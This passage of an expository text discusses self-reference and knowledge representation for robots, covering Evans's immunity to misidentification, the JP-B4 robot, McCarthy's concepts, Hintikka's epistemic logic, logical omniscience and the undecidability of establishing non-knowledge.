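Sydney Shoemaker and Gareth Evans explained why people can sense their own bodies from within without identifying anyone. Suppose someone on a crowded sofa sees a pair of crossed legs and judges "my legs are crossed", but the legs are a neighbour's. This would be an *error through misidentification*, in which a person knows that something is true of a particular thing and is wrong only in taking that thing to be themselves. Shoemaker argued in 1968 that judgements such as "I feel pain" are immune to this error. Evans, in *The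 Varieties of Reference* (1982), applied the idea to the body. Someone who feels from within that their legs are crossed can't sensibly ask, "Someone's legs are crossed, but are they mine?"

The person on the sofa has two premises, that those legs are crossed and that those legs are mine, and the second may be false. Someone who feels their legs has no such second premise. They can still be wrong that their legs are crossed, for instance after an anaesthetic, because the immunity to error covers only whose legs they are.

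Explaining thought about oneself as mastery of the word "I" is circular, because mastering the word already requires thinking about oneself. To avoid this circle, José Luis Bermúdez in 1998 looked for forms of self-awareness that need neither words nor concepts. He included proprioception, the sensing of one's own body, because it uses "information channels that do not yield information about anybody's bodily properties except my own", as quoted by Anderson and Perlis. If he is right, an infant can be aware of its limbs as its own before it has a concept of "I".

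Anderson and Perlis think this leaves something out. A man can notice someone with a beard and a checked shirt in a mirror and not realise that he is looking at himself. They want to know how any information, conceptual or not, gets attached to oneself. To answer this, they imagine a robot, JP-B4, that is leaking oil. Its memory contains one rule that a leaking robot needs repair, and another that calls a routine to find that robot, grab it and tow it to the repair shop.

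If JP-B4 now concludes "I am leaking oil", it looks for a robot called "I" and reports that it can't find one. The word has done nothing to make the robot act on itself. Anderson and Perlis then change the routine so that, given the name "JP-B4", the robot drives itself to the shop. For this robot, the plain name "JP-B4" now does the job that "I" did for Perry. They count a symbol as a self-representation if it meets three conditions:

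- The robot uses the symbol to represent something.
- The symbol represents that robot.
- Any action that the robot directs at something under that symbol is in fact directed at the robot itself.

For Perry, "the only bearded philosopher in the market" meets the first two conditions but fails the third, because if he acted on it, he would look for someone else.

The robot also has to file information under the right symbol. Joint-angle sensors report on only one robot, so a designer can have them label every report "JP-B4" without the robot having to work out whom it concerns. Cameras detect many objects, but a designer can put the robot at the origin of its map of the surroundings and file whatever the camera detects there under "JP-B4". The joint sensors also locate the elbow on that map, so the robot can see oil at its elbow and conclude that JP-B4 is leaking.

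Anderson and Perlis propose that people have a comparable mental symbol, which they write SR\*. The bodily senses attach this symbol to the information they provide, vision and other systems share it, and people express it in speech as "I". JP-B4 is a thought experiment, and the evidence that people work this way is indirect. But the thought experiment is enough to answer the objection that a robot must understand "I" before it can act on its own low battery, because the robot only needs a connection from its gauge to its motors that no other robot's gauge has.

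### Rubber hands and crossed wires

Sight can mislead people about their own bodies, as the psychologists Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen showed in 1998 with the *rubber hand illusion*. Ten participants each rested their left arm on a table, hidden behind a screen. They watched a life-sized rubber hand while the experimenters used two paintbrushes to stroke it and the hidden hand at the same time. After ten minutes, participants tended to agree that they had felt the touch where they saw the rubber hand, and that the rubber hand had felt like their own.

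In another experiment the stroking lasted up to half an hour. Participants then shut their eyes and moved their right index finger under the table until it seemed level with their left. They missed in the direction of the rubber hand, and those who reported the illusion for longer missed by more. When the strokes were out of sync, the illusion was much weaker.

The rubber hand illusion is less of a problem for Evans than it looks, even though people seem to take a piece of rubber for part of themselves. A participant who judges "I am being touched" is right about who is being touched. The judgement "my hand is over there" is wrong about where the hand is, not about whose it is. "That rubber hand is mine" does get the owner wrong, but it depends on looking at a particular object, as on the crowded sofa. Similarly, Anderson and Perlis think the illusion breaks the link between where an arm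 is and where it seems to be, but not the link between a sensation and the self. They point to a patient with brain lesions who sometimes felt a third left arm, which she also experienced as her own.

Psychologists still dispute how to interpret the illusion. Some attribute much of the reported feeling to suggestibility and to participants' guesses about what the experimenters expect. Others reply that the timing of sight and touch has effects that suggestion doesn't explain. People can also make pointing errors without reporting any feeling of ownership, so the two measures may reflect different processes. If suggestion does produce much of the feeling, statements such as "that hand is mine" are weak evidence about the body sense, and so weak evidence either for or against Evans.

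A harder test is a radio fault that feeds the household robot the reading from another robot's gauge. The other robot's battery is at 18 per cent, while the household robot's is at 80. The household robot stores Value(Charge, s₁) = 18 and goes to the charger. The gauge is accurate, so the robot is wrong only about whose battery is at 18 per cent. This looks like exactly the error that was supposed to be impossible.

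A defender of Evans can reply that his claim covers only the normal way of sensing one's own body, which excludes a radio link to someone else's battery. This reply saves the claim but makes the immunity depend on the wiring. Anderson and Perlis accept that consequence, even for awareness of one's own mental states. If JP-B4 received another robot's perceptions without a label, it could conclude that it was seeing a tiger when only the other robot was. Anderson and Perlis hold that immunity lasts as long as the parts of the system that identify things and attribute states to them work together properly, and that damage or crossed wires can end it.

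The designer can guard against crossed wires by giving each gauge a serial number and having the robot accept only readings from the gauge fitted in itself, but the condition "fitted in itself" needs a term for the robot.

### Leaving "I" out and putting it in

McCarthy has a formal way to leave the term out. An agent can use just Holds(Hungry, s), as long as the formula is in an *inner context*, where every sentence is about the agent. He compares this to how people in 2004 could talk for a whole evening as though George W. Bush were permanently President, and mention dates only when they needed them.

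To refer to a context from outside, McCarthy uses the expression Ist(c, p), which means that the sentence p is true in the context c. One of his examples puts Pat's intention to eat dinner at home inside the context Awareness(Pat), where the term I stands for Pat. In the warehouse, a controller that trusts the gauges could use a rule of the same kind:

∀r ∀s (Ist(Awareness(r), Holds(LowBattery, s)) → Holds(LowBattery(r), s))

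This takes the sentence from robot r's inner context, where no name is needed, and adds the name when moving the sentence out of that context. Ist applies to a whole sentence, as "knows that" does. The controller therefore needs either an extension of logic or an ontology in which sentences are objects, while a robot that stays inside its own context needs neither.

In *Indexical Knowledge in Robot Plans* (1990), the computer scientists Yves Lespérance and Hector Levesque put the agent into the logic, an idea they credit to Perry and especially Lewis. A sentence in their logic is true or false at a combination of a world, an agent and a time, rather than at a possible world alone, as in ordinary modal logic. The terms *self* and *now* refer to that agent and that time, and *here* is short for the position of *self*. Know(p) means that *self* knows p *now*. It holds if p is true at every combination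 compatible with what *self* knows, and these combinations can differ in who *self* is and what time it is, as well as in what the world is like.

Their robot moves on a grid, and one of its basic actions is PICKUP. They assume that if an object is here and the agent is holding nothing, PICKUP is possible and results in the agent holding that object. They define an agent as having the *ability* to achieve a goal by a basic action if it knows which action this is and knows that doing it will achieve the goal. Now suppose the robot knows that an object is here and that it is holding nothing.

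1. At every combination the robot's knowledge leaves open, there is an object at self's position and self is holding nothing.
2. At each of these, PICKUP results in self's holding an object, by the assumption about PICKUP.
3. The robot therefore knows that PICKUP will result in its holding an object.
4. The robot knows which action PICKUP is, because it is one of its basic actions.
5. The robot can get hold of an object by doing PICKUP.

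The robot doesn't need to know its coordinates or which object it will pick up. But suppose it is at (2, 3) and knows only that there is an object at (2, 3) and that its hand is empty. For all it knows, it is at (5, 1) with nothing beside it, so line 1 fails and the conclusion no longer follows. Knowing that there is an object where a robot called ROB is standing doesn't help either, if the robot doesn't know that it is ROB.

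Relative positions are enough for objects further away. If the robot knows that an object is one square in front of it and that its hand is empty, it can move forward and then do PICKUP. In *Indexical Knowledge and Robot Action*, Lesperance and Levesque (1995) draw the general lesson that a robot that knows an object's relative position can usually fetch it without knowing the absolute one. The logic also covers the case of Lingens and his books. If the robot's map puts the only object of a certain shape at (2, 3), and the robot senses an object of that shape here, it learns that here is (2, 3).

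This extends logic with a new operator and a new semantics. But Lesperance and Levesque are describing what a robot must know to be able to act, which is a designer's question about the robot's knowledge. To pick the object up, the robot could use one first-order rule, that it should do PICKUP in s if Holds(ObjectHere, s) is true and Holds(HandFull, s) is false. The AI paper *Now*, which addresses the same problem, recommends something close to this. It agrees with Perry that rational action needs indexicality, but would build indexicality into the way reasoning and acting interact, not into the language in which the robot stores its beliefs.

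### When the robot needs a term for itself

The robot needs "I" if its reasoning covers several agents. Suppose the warehouse robots share one charger, and the robot with the least charge goes first. Each robot has to compare Value(Charge(I), s) with Value(Charge(r), s) for every other robot r, so it needs a term for itself. Robots that share their perceptions need one even more. Anderson and Perlis imagine a rescue team in which one robot on a track sees a train coming while another has to keep still to avoid a tiger. If the robots pool these beliefs without recording whose they are, the robot on the track may keep still and the one near the tiger may run.

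An agent can have the same need when it is alone with a mirror. *Fitting Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (Turner, 2009) describes a man who sees an inkspot on someone's collar without realising that he is looking in a mirror. He thinks "his collar is stained" and has no reason to change his own shirt. Similarly, a robot that sees the reflection of a robot dripping oil in a polished door needs the further premise that the reflected robot is itself to conclude that it is leaking. It can test this premise by raising its arm and checking whether the reflected arm rises at the same time. The humanoid trained by Chen and colleagues used much the same evidence when it identified its own outline by matching it to its joint angles.

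Reports by others bring back the message about bay 3. Let Occupant(Bay3, s) be the robot in bay 3 in situation s. The robot can then reason as follows:

1. Holds(LowBattery(Occupant(Bay3, s₁)), s₁), from the message.
2. Occupant(Bay3, s₁) = I, because the robot's sensors detect the bay's marker directly beneath it and each bay has room for only one robot.
3. Holds(LowBattery(I), s₁), from lines 1 and 2, because equals may replace equals.

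Every line is first-order, and I is an ordinary constant in the logic. It refers to the robot as itself because the robot's own sensors record their readings under that constant and its own motors respond to those readings. The reasoning depends on line 2, which the message can't supply. *On Knowing Who I Am* (Perry, 2023) retells the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda's story of a soldier who performs heroic deeds in battle and then loses his memory through an injury. The soldier could read every report about the hero and still lack his own line 2, unless something in a report matched what he could see or feel for himself, such as a scar.

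## Why does ordinary logic go wrong when the fact concerns one's own knowledge?

The robot in bay 3 found out about its own battery by replacing "the robot in bay 3" with "I". It used the rule that two terms for the same thing can replace each other, but this rule gives wrong results inside a sentence about what someone knows.

### Two people on one line

The household robot's directory gives Mary's number as 555-0100 and has no entry for Mike. Suppose Mike has just moved in with Mary and shares her line, but nobody has told the robot. An engineer who treats "knows" as an ordinary predicate relating the robot to a number can reason as follows:

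1. Knows(Robot, Telephone(Mary)), because the number is in the directory.
2. Telephone(Mary) = Telephone(Mike), because they share a line.
3. Knows(Robot, Telephone(Mike)), from lines 1 and 2, because equals may replace equals.

Both premises are true and the conclusion is false. If someone asks the robot to ring Mike, it can't.

*First Order Theories of Individual Concepts and Propositions* (McCarthy 2000, first published in 1979) contrasts knowing a telephone number with dialling one. If Mike and Mary have the same number and Pat dials Mike's, then he has dialled Mary's, whether or not he realises it. But he can know Mike's number without knowing Mary's. Philosophers call this failure of substitution *opacity*. McCarthy takes his explanation from the logician Gottlob Frege, who distinguished two uses of a phrase in 1892. On one reading of Frege, "Mike's telephone number" stands for the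 number itself after "dialled", but for the concept of that number after "knows". Opacity affects only what comes after "knows". If the robot knows Mary's number and is the oldest machine in the house, then the oldest machine in the house knows Mary's number.

Substitution works for hunger as it does for dialling. If Mike is hungry and Mike is Mary's lodger, then Mary's lodger is hungry, even if Mary has noticed neither fact. But a statement about hunger becomes opaque when it follows "knows that". Mary may know that her lodger is hungry without knowing that the local chess champion is hungry, even though they are the same person. The word "knows" causes the opacity, whatever the knowledge is about. The robot's sentence "my battery is low" avoids this opacity because it describes a battery and doesn't mention knowledge.

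It may seem that a robot reasoning about its own knowledge can't make the engineer's mistake. To use line 2, the robot must have line 2 in its memory, and then it really can work out Mike's number. But suppose the robot learns at noon that Mike and Mary have shared a line since yesterday. It also remembers what it knew in the morning, in situation s₀:

- Knows(I, Telephone(Mary), s₀)
- ¬Knows(I, Telephone(Mike), s₀)

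Replacing Telephone(Mary) with Telephone(Mike) in the first sentence now produces a sentence that contradicts the second. From that contradiction the robot could prove anything, including that its battery is full. A robot therefore has to deal with opacity if it remembers being ignorant or reasons about what other people know.

### A knowledge operator and possible worlds

The usual repair is a modal operator. The Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka gave the standard account of such operators for knowledge in his book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). Its central idea is that what an agent knows rules out some ways the world could be and leaves others open. A world v is *accessible* from a world w if v is compatible with everything the agent knows in w. The truth condition for the operator K is then:

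Kp is true at w if and only if p is true at every world accessible from w.

Two worlds are enough for the telephone example:

- In w₁, Mary's number is 555-0100 and so is Mike's.
- In w₂, Mary's number is 555-0100 and Mike's is 555-0101.

Let w₁ be the actual world, and let both worlds be accessible from each of them. At w₁ the robot knows that Mary's number is 555-0100, because this is true in both worlds. It doesn't know that Mike's number is 555-0100, because this is false in w₂, even though the two numbers are equal at w₁. The operator K gives the right answers, provided the logic no longer lets us substitute equals inside K unless the agent knows they are equal.

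The model also distinguishes knowing that Mike has a number from knowing which number he has, a difference that English can obscure. The robot knows that Mike has some number, K∃n(Telephone(Mike) = n), because he has one in each world. It doesn't know which number he has, which would require ∃n K(Telephone(Mike) = n), a single number that is Mike's in every accessible world. Mary has the same number in every accessible world, so the robot knows hers.

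Logicians usually consider four axioms for K:

- Distribution: K(p → q) → (Kp → Kq)
- Truth: Kp → p
- Positive introspection: Kp → KKp
- Negative introspection: ¬Kp → K¬Kp

By the truth axiom, nobody knows anything false. By *positive introspection*, whoever knows something knows that they know it, and by *negative introspection*, whoever doesn't know something knows that they don't. Distribution follows from the truth condition alone. Each of the others corresponds to a condition on accessibility:

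- The truth axiom holds if every world is accessible from itself.
- Positive introspection holds if, whenever v is accessible from w and u is accessible from v, u is also accessible from w.
- Negative introspection holds if, whenever u and v are both accessible from w, v is accessible from u.

The two-world model satisfies all three conditions, so at w₁ the robot knows that it knows Mary's number and knows that it doesn't know Mike's.

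Positive introspection fails in a slightly different model. Suppose a third world, in which Mary has another number, is accessible from w₂ but not from w₁. At w₁ the robot still knows Mary's number. But for all it knows it is in w₂, where it wouldn't know her number, so it doesn't know that it knows. The model doesn't show whether real agents are ever in this position.

Negative introspection has a more everyday counterexample. Suppose the directory does list a number for Mike, 555-0199, but it is out of date. The robot doesn't know that Mike's number is 555-0199, because that is no longer his number. But the robot trusts the entry, so it doesn't know that it lacks this knowledge. Hintikka accepted positive introspection but rejected negative introspection. Computer scientists often assume both, which is reasonable for a machine whose stored information is all correct.

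McCarthy (1977), in *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence*, argued against using modal logic to represent knowledge, partly because it "involves changing the logic". He added that a robot also needs to represent belief, wanting and necessity, and he expected the semantics to become extremely complex if one system had a modal operator for each.

### Separate terms for concepts

McCarthy's alternative keeps the rule about equals and changes what "knows" relates the robot to. One term names Mike's telephone number and a different term names the concept of it. In his 2004 slides he marks terms for concepts by doubling the first letter, so MMike is the concept of Mike, and TTelephone(MMike) is the concept of Mike's telephone number. A function Denot leads from each concept to the thing it is a concept of:

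- Denot(MMike) = Mike
- ∀P (Denot(TTelephone(P)) = Telephone(Denot(P)))

The robot's knowledge of Mary's number is written Knows(Robot, TTelephone(MMary)), where TTelephone(MMary) is the concept of her number. Since Mary and Mike share a line, Denot(TTelephone(MMary)) = Denot(TTelephone(MMike)), which means that the two concepts denote the same number. But the sentence about knowledge contains no term for the number itself, so this equation doesn't allow Mike's concept to replace Mary's. To conclude falsely that the robot knows Mike's number, the engineer would need TTelephone(MMary) = TTelephone(MMike), and McCarthy thinks it reasonable to assert that these concepts are different.

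The robot should still be able to conclude that it knows Mike's number once it learns about the shared line. If KnowsThat relates an agent to a proposition and EEqual(X, Y) is the proposition that X and Y denote the same thing, the designer can add:

∀X ∀Y ((Knows(Robot, X) ∧ KnowsThat(Robot, EEqual(X, Y))) → Knows(Robot, Y))

McCarthy says only that one needs "suitable axioms about knowledge" here, which is the usual burden that reification places on the designer.

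McCarthy also connects knowing a number with knowing that something is the case. He supposes that each number has a standard concept, which for a telephone number would presumably correspond to its digits. An agent knows the value of X if it knows, for some number n, that X equals the standard concept of n. He thinks this definition is clear enough for integers but sees no obvious way to extend it to knowing a person.

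Standard concepts let McCarthy express distinctions that are awkward in English. His example is Kepler, who knew that 9 is composite (a product of smaller whole numbers) but not that there are nine planets, as astronomers counted them in 1979. Kepler therefore knew of the actual number of planets that it is composite, but according to McCarthy, he didn't know that the number of planets is composite. Kepler counted six planets, and six is also composite, but McCarthy's point still holds if Kepler was right for the wrong reason. Similarly, the robot knows of Mike's number that it ends in a zero, because it knows this about 555-0100, but it doesn't know that Mike's number ends in a zero.

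Knowledge about knowledge can't be expressed by putting one Knows inside another, because the predicate makes a sentence that is true or false. McCarthy points out that if Pat's knowledge related him to a truth value, there would be only two things for him to know, and he would know either all true statements or none. The designer therefore needs a function KKnows whose value is a proposition. Knows(Joe, KKnows(PPat, TTelephone(MMike))) then means that Joe knows whether Pat knows Mike's number. If the robot replaces both Joe and Pat, the formula means that the robot knows whether it knows the number.

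McCarthy claimed in 1977 that the approach had "so far no disadvantages", but his fuller paper is more cautious. Because the approach treats propositions as objects, the logic's connectives can't join them, so McCarthy introduces functions for "and", "or", "not" and "implies" that build new propositions. To form a proposition such as "all Mike's children have Mike's number", he adds special objects that act as variables inside concepts, and functions that substitute one concept into another. He is "not very confident" of this part, and he "reluctantly" uses possible worlds to give the inner variables their values. He also reports Lewis Creary's finding that the formalism couldn't express every reading of "Pat knows that Mike knows what Joan last asserted". McCarthy thought that concepts of concepts would solve this without leaving first-order logic.

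He has built a second logical language inside the first and described it with first-order axioms. Sentences that don't involve concepts keep their form and meaning, so a designer who adds knowledge to the household robot doesn't have to rewrite anything about its battery or elbow.

### Quoted sentences and the easiest phone number

A designer can also relate the robot to a sentence, as in KnowsThat(Robot, 'Telephone(Mary) = 555-0100'). The sentence is a particular string of symbols, and the quotation marks prevent substitution inside it. For example, "Mary" has four letters, but if Mary is the landlady, it doesn't follow that "the landlady" has four letters.

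Schubert uses quotation to deal with a trap in the idea of knowing a value. Suppose his robot has the fact HasNumber(Bill, '123-4567'). It seems natural to define "I know Bill's number" as "there is an x such that I know that Bill has number x". The stored fact implies this in two steps, by positive introspection and by replacing the number with "there is an x". But the same steps work for a less useful fact:

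1. HasNumber(Bill, EasiestNumber), because someone has said that Bill has the easiest phone number.
2. Know(I, HasNumber(Bill, EasiestNumber)), from line 1, by positive introspection.
3. ∃x Know(I, HasNumber(Bill, x)), from line 2.

The robot has concluded that it knows Bill's number, but it has nothing to dial. Schubert blocks the proof by requiring that the sentence the robot knows contain the number itself in quotation marks. He takes "there is an x" to mean that replacing x with some *expression* gives a true sentence. The expression 123-4567 passes this test, while EasiestNumber does not. Schubert finds a similar problem in arithmetic. A program asked for a number equal to 123 + 321 could prove that one exists from the fact that 123 + 321 = 123 + 321, but the person asking tacitly wants an answer in decimal digits.

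The other two repairs also need a restriction to handle the example of the easiest phone number. In the possible-worlds account, EasiestNumber may name different numbers in different worlds, so the logic must not let "there is an x" replace it inside K. In McCarthy's account, the concept of the easiest number isn't a standard concept. All three approaches therefore need to privilege some way of specifying a number, and the right way depends on what the robot has to do with the number. Digits are right for dialling, but they would be little help to a robot that had to recognise the number from keypad tones.

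Quotation treats 'Telephone(Mary) = Telephone(Mike)' and 'Telephone(Mike) = Telephone(Mary)' as different strings, so a robot could know one without the other unless an axiom rules this out. With concepts, the designer can choose whether the two equations are the same proposition, and McCarthy considers declaring that they are. Quotation also lets a robot form sentences about its own sentences, which can produce paradoxes.

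### Looking the number up

So far the robot's knowledge has not changed. In 1977 *Reasoning about Knowledge and Action*, by the computer scientist Robert Moore, brought Hintikka's account into the situation calculus. It treated possible worlds as situations and stated the truth condition for knowledge as a first-order axiom. In 1993 Richard Scherl and Hector Levesque combined Moore's idea with a solution to the frame problem, so that a designer could also derive what the robot still doesn't know after it acts.

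Let Compatible(s′, s) mean that s′ is compatible with everything the robot knows in s. "The robot knows in s that Mike's number is n" becomes:

∀s′ (Compatible(s′, s) → Telephone(Mike, s′) = n)

This formula has no modal operator, since accessibility is an ordinary predicate and "knows" is an abbreviation. Suppose the robot is in situation a, where Mary and Mike both have the number 555-0100. In situation b, Mike has 555-0101 instead. Both situations are compatible with what the robot knows in a. Replacing equals with equals no longer causes an error, because Telephone(Mary, a) = Telephone(Mike, a) is true but the corresponding equation for b is false. A claim about the robot's knowledge concerns both situations, and the rule doesn't allow the replacement in b.

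Most actions carry the robot's alternatives forward. If the robot recharges in s, the compatible situations afterwards are those that result from recharging in a situation that was compatible before:

∀s ∀s″ (Compatible(s″, Result(Recharge, s)) ↔ ∃s′ (Compatible(s′, s) ∧ s″ = Result(Recharge, s′)))

The robot therefore comes off the charger knowing that it has recharged and still not knowing Mike's number. Looking the number up in a newer directory adds one condition, which removes the alternatives where Mike's number differs from the real one:

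∀s ∀s″ (Compatible(s″, Result(LookUp, s)) ↔ ∃s′ (Compatible(s′, s) ∧ s″ = Result(LookUp, s′) ∧ Telephone(Mike, s′) = Telephone(Mike, s)))

The derivation for the household robot is short:

1. The situations compatible with what the robot knows in a are a and b.
2. Mike's number is 555-0100 in a and 555-0101 in b, so b fails the added condition.
3. After the robot looks the number up in a, the only compatible situation is therefore Result(LookUp, a).
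4. Looking up a number doesn't change it, so Mike's number there is 555-0100.
5. The robot now knows that Mike's number is 555-0100.

The robot can also plan with these axioms. In b, looking the number up would leave only the situation in which the number is 555-0101. So in each situation the robot considers possible, it would know Mike's number after looking it up. It can work this out before it knows the number, which is enough to make "look it up, then dial it" a sensible plan. McCarthy had called the relation between knowledge and ability perhaps the most immediate problem in AI that required concepts, but Moore tackled it with situations instead.

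Scherl and Levesque proved that if accessibility satisfies the conditions for introspection at the start, it continues to satisfy them as the robot acts. Their axioms suit a robot that makes no mistakes. The condition for LookUp compares each alternative with Mike's *real* number, so an old directory can't mislead the robot. The designer needs a more complicated account to let the robot acquire a false belief and later correct it.

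### How literally to take the division

Only some of these repairs extend logic. The modal operator does, and so does Schubert's quantifier over expressions, because it doesn't range over objects in the usual way. Concepts and quoted sentences alone only add to what the logic talks about. A designer could get the effect of Schubert's quantifier without extending logic by letting ordinary variables range over strings of digits and using a function that inserts a string into a sentence. Moore's method adds a relation between situations, which the theory already included to describe the battery and the elbow.

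A sentence such as "I know Mary's number" therefore doesn't strictly require an extension of first-order logic. McCarthy wrote that his paper treats knowledge "without extending the logic in any way", and in *Concepts of Logical AI* (McCarthy 2000) he asks only for "extensions to the way logic is used". The remaining difference is that a designer must deal with substitution for telephone numbers but not for the battery gauge. Hunger requires a theory of how things are in a situation. Knowledge also requires either a way to distinguish descriptions of the same thing or a set of situations that the robot isn't in but, as far as it can tell, might be in.

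If any operator with a truth condition like Hintikka's can become a predicate over worlds, then whether the robot "needs" an extension of logic depends partly on the designer's taste in notation. The choice still has practical consequences. McCarthy points out that many problem-solving programs already used first-order logic, so they could use his theory without a new inference engine. However, a general procedure can decide the validity of any formula in the simplest modal logics of knowledge, which have no quantifiers, while no such procedure exists for first-order logic as a whole. An engineer who needs only those formulas may do better with the operator.

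Some programs can ignore this problem. McCarthy observes that many AI programs rarely replace equals with equals, so it makes no difference whether their formulas stand for objects or concepts. For example, a robot that only matches names against its directory will never infer from a fact about Mary's number that it knows Mike's.

### Knowing too much

The possible-worlds account leads to a problem philosophers call *logical omniscience*. Suppose the robot knows p, and q follows logically from p. Then p is true at every accessible world, so q is too, and the robot knows q. The robot therefore knows every logical consequence of what it knows, however long the proof. It also knows every logical truth, since these hold at all worlds.

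Schubert imagines a realistic exchange in which a robot, asked whether 76543 is a prime number, replies that it doesn't immediately know, thinks for a moment and then says that it is. This makes no sense on the possible-worlds account, because if the truths of arithmetic hold in every possible world, the robot knew the answer all along and its thinking added nothing. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap met the same difficulty. According to McCarthy, he could treat logically equivalent expressions as having the same meaning when he discussed necessity, but he needed a stricter test of sameness of meaning for knowledge. Otherwise, it would follow that everyone knows Fermat's last theorem if it is true.

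This matters when a robot has to decide what to do next. If its memory contains Mary's number and a long chain of facts from which it could eventually work out that Mike shares her line, then under K it already knows Mike's number. But it can't dial yet, and has to choose between thinking further and calling the operator. K doesn't distinguish between a number the robot knows and one it could work out.

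Hintikka replied in 1962 by reinterpreting the formulas. If someone knows p and denies its consequence q, another person can correct them by argument, without supplying new information. On this view, the axioms concern which claims about a person's knowledge are defensible, and they don't predict what the person will say. Later writers similarly distinguish *implicit* knowledge, which is everything that follows from what an agent has stored, from *explicit* knowledge, which the agent has available. This reply works well for an engineer who wants to know whether the robot's memory contains enough information to reach Mike, but it doesn't help the robot, which has the information and hasn't yet extracted it.

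Other replies change the model. One adds *impossible worlds*, in which the laws of logic or arithmetic fail. If 76543 is not prime in some accessible impossible world, the robot doesn't know that it is prime. But unless something limits which impossible worlds are accessible, the robot may know two facts without knowing even their most obvious consequence. In 1988 Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern published another approach, which keeps ordinary worlds and adds a set of sentences the agent is aware of. The agent explicitly knows a sentence only if it is in this set and true at every accessible world. The designer can therefore choose exactly which consequences the agent misses, though the added set now determines this instead of the worlds.

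Schubert and Aaron Kaplan replace possible worlds with a computation. In their model of belief, a mechanism called TELL stores information and another called ASK retrieves it. The agent believes a sentence if ASK returns yes. ASK may make many inferences, but it has to finish within limits. Schubert thinks that most people who consider whether Copenhagen is north of Rome will find that they already believe it, although they have probably never stored that sentence. Such a query can't settle whether 4567 is prime. The model thus avoids both omniscience and the opposite extreme, in which an agent need not believe any consequence of its beliefs. To introspect, the robot runs ASK on a sentence and concludes that it knows the sentence if the answer is yes and that it doesn't if the answer is no.

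This last reply seems best for a robot, because it ties "I know" to what the robot can produce in the time it has. But the designer loses the general laws of the possible-worlds account. What follows from the robot's beliefs now depends on the details of its retrieval program, and two robots with the same stored sentences may know different things.

Omniscience can be a problem whether or not we extend logic. Moore's first-order version and Hintikka's operator both have this problem because they define knowledge as truth in all the alternatives. McCarthy's concepts and Schubert's quoted sentences start without it, because nothing follows about the robot's knowledge until the designer adds axioms. But if those axioms make the robot know all the basic laws of logic and everything that follows in one step from what it knows, repeating that step makes it omniscient.

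### Dinner at home and dry weather

McCarthy's lists of things to be aware of include many that are neither bodily conditions nor knowledge, such as an intention to eat dinner at home and a hope that it won't rain tomorrow. Both are about events in the world rather than knowledge, but substitution still fails within what the person intends or hopes.

Suppose Pat intends to eat dinner at home, where a pipe has just burst. Pat's home is the house with the burst pipe, but Pat doesn't intend to eat dinner in the house with the burst pipe. In his notes on self-awareness, McCarthy adds that the general act of eating dinner is logically different from eating a particular steak, Steak7642. Pat may eat Steak7642 without having intended to eat that one. In the April 2004 notes, McCarthy writes the intention with ordinary terms for home and dinner. In the August slides, he doubles the first letters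 of those terms, as he does for Mike's telephone number, so that the intention relates Pat to concepts.

Because intentions and hopes have content, they can also concern things that don't exist. When Pat forms his intention in the morning, there may be no dinner yet, and if he works late there may never be one. An ordinary predicate relating Pat to a dinner would imply that the dinner exists. McCarthy's concepts avoid this because a concept need not denote anything. His example is Pegasus, the winged horse, which we can describe as a horse without implying that it exists.

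The same is true of the hope. Suppose tomorrow is the last day on which rain could save Mary's vegetables. A robot that has to carry a parcel across the garden may hope that it won't rain tomorrow without hoping that it won't rain on the last day on which rain could save the vegetables. McCarthy thinks a machine should sometimes be aware of its hopes. He regards hopes as definite mental objects that can last for years, much longer than any state of the neurons, and thinks such structures are probably worth building into robots.

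The axioms for knowledge don't carry over to hope and intention. Whatever someone knows is true, but a person can hope for dry weather and get rain. It is even less plausible that an agent intends every consequence of what it intends than that it knows every consequence of what it knows. The household robot intends to carry a parcel upstairs and knows that this will use 12 percentage points of its charge, but it doesn't intend to drain its battery. If it did, it would have a reason to find another way to use up the charge when someone cancelled the delivery. If a designer defined what the robot intends as whatever is true in all the worlds that fit its intentions, every necessary consequence of the plan would count as intended.

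Intentions and hopes are therefore opaque, as knowledge is, even when the robot isn't thinking about the contents of its own mind as such. Hunger is different only because Holds(Hungry, s) leaves out what the agent is hungry for. If the agent wants the last slice of cake, and that slice is the one Mary dropped on the floor, we can't substitute one description for the other and conclude that the agent wants the slice Mary dropped.

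## Why is it harder to establish that one does not know?

The robot needs very different evidence for "I know Mary's number" and "I do not know Mike's number", although the two sentences are equally opaque. To show that it knows Mary's number, it needs one proof that ends in Telephone(Mary) = 555-0100, and the directory entry is already a one-line proof. For Mike, it has to show that no proof from anything in its memory ends in his number. *Non-knowledge* is the conclusion that one does not know something and cannot infer it from what one has. Many failed attempts at a proof don't establish it, since the next attempt might succeed by using the fact that Mike lives with Mary.

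### A list that no program can produce

A first-order proof is a finite string of symbols, and a program can check whether a given string is a proof from the robot's beliefs. The program can therefore go through all strings in order of length and print the last line of each proof it finds. Eventually it prints every sentence that follows from those beliefs.

No program can do the same for the sentences that don't follow, at least not for every set of beliefs:

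1. Suppose that a program could list every sentence that doesn't follow from a given set of beliefs.
2. Run it in alternation with the program that lists the sentences that do follow.
3. Any sentence we ask about must then turn up on one of the two lists after a finite time.
4. The two programs together would therefore decide, for any beliefs and any sentence, whether the sentence follows.
5. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each proved in 1936 that no program can decide this.

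Logicians call such a question *semi-decidable*. The search eventually ends if the answer is yes, but it may run forever if the answer is no. A robot that has looked for a proof of Mike's number for an hour without finding one can't tell from that whether to stop.

The result concerns only a single program that would work for all beliefs. A robot can still recognise its ignorance in many of the cases it actually meets.

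### Two models of the directory

Suppose the robot believes only that Mary's number is 555-0100, that Mary and Mike are different people, and that different strings of digits are different numbers. Two models show that it can't work out Mike's number. Both contain Mary, Mike and all the telephone numbers, and Mary's number is 555-0100 in both. Mike's number is 555-0100 in the first model and 555-0101 in the second.

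All the robot's beliefs are true in both models. "Mike's number is 555-0100" is false in the second model, and the corresponding sentence for any other number is false in the first. So no sentence giving Mike's number follows from the robot's beliefs, and these two small models are enough to rule out infinitely many possible proofs.

If the robot also believes that Mike lives with Mary and that people who live together share a line, the second model no longer fits its beliefs, and the number 555-0100 follows from them. The robot therefore has to check its models against everything it believes about telephones and the people who use them, including beliefs that aren't in the directory.

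### What Gödel's second theorem rules out

The two models also show that the robot's beliefs are consistent, because contradictory beliefs have no model. Any proof that a system does not know something also shows that the system is consistent, since an inconsistent system can prove every statement, as Charlesworth (2016) notes. For example, suppose an old directory gives Mary's number as 555-0100, a new one gives it as 555-0102, and the robot believes both directories and also that nobody has two numbers. Ordinary logic then lets the robot prove that Mike's number is 555-0100 and also that it is 555-0101.

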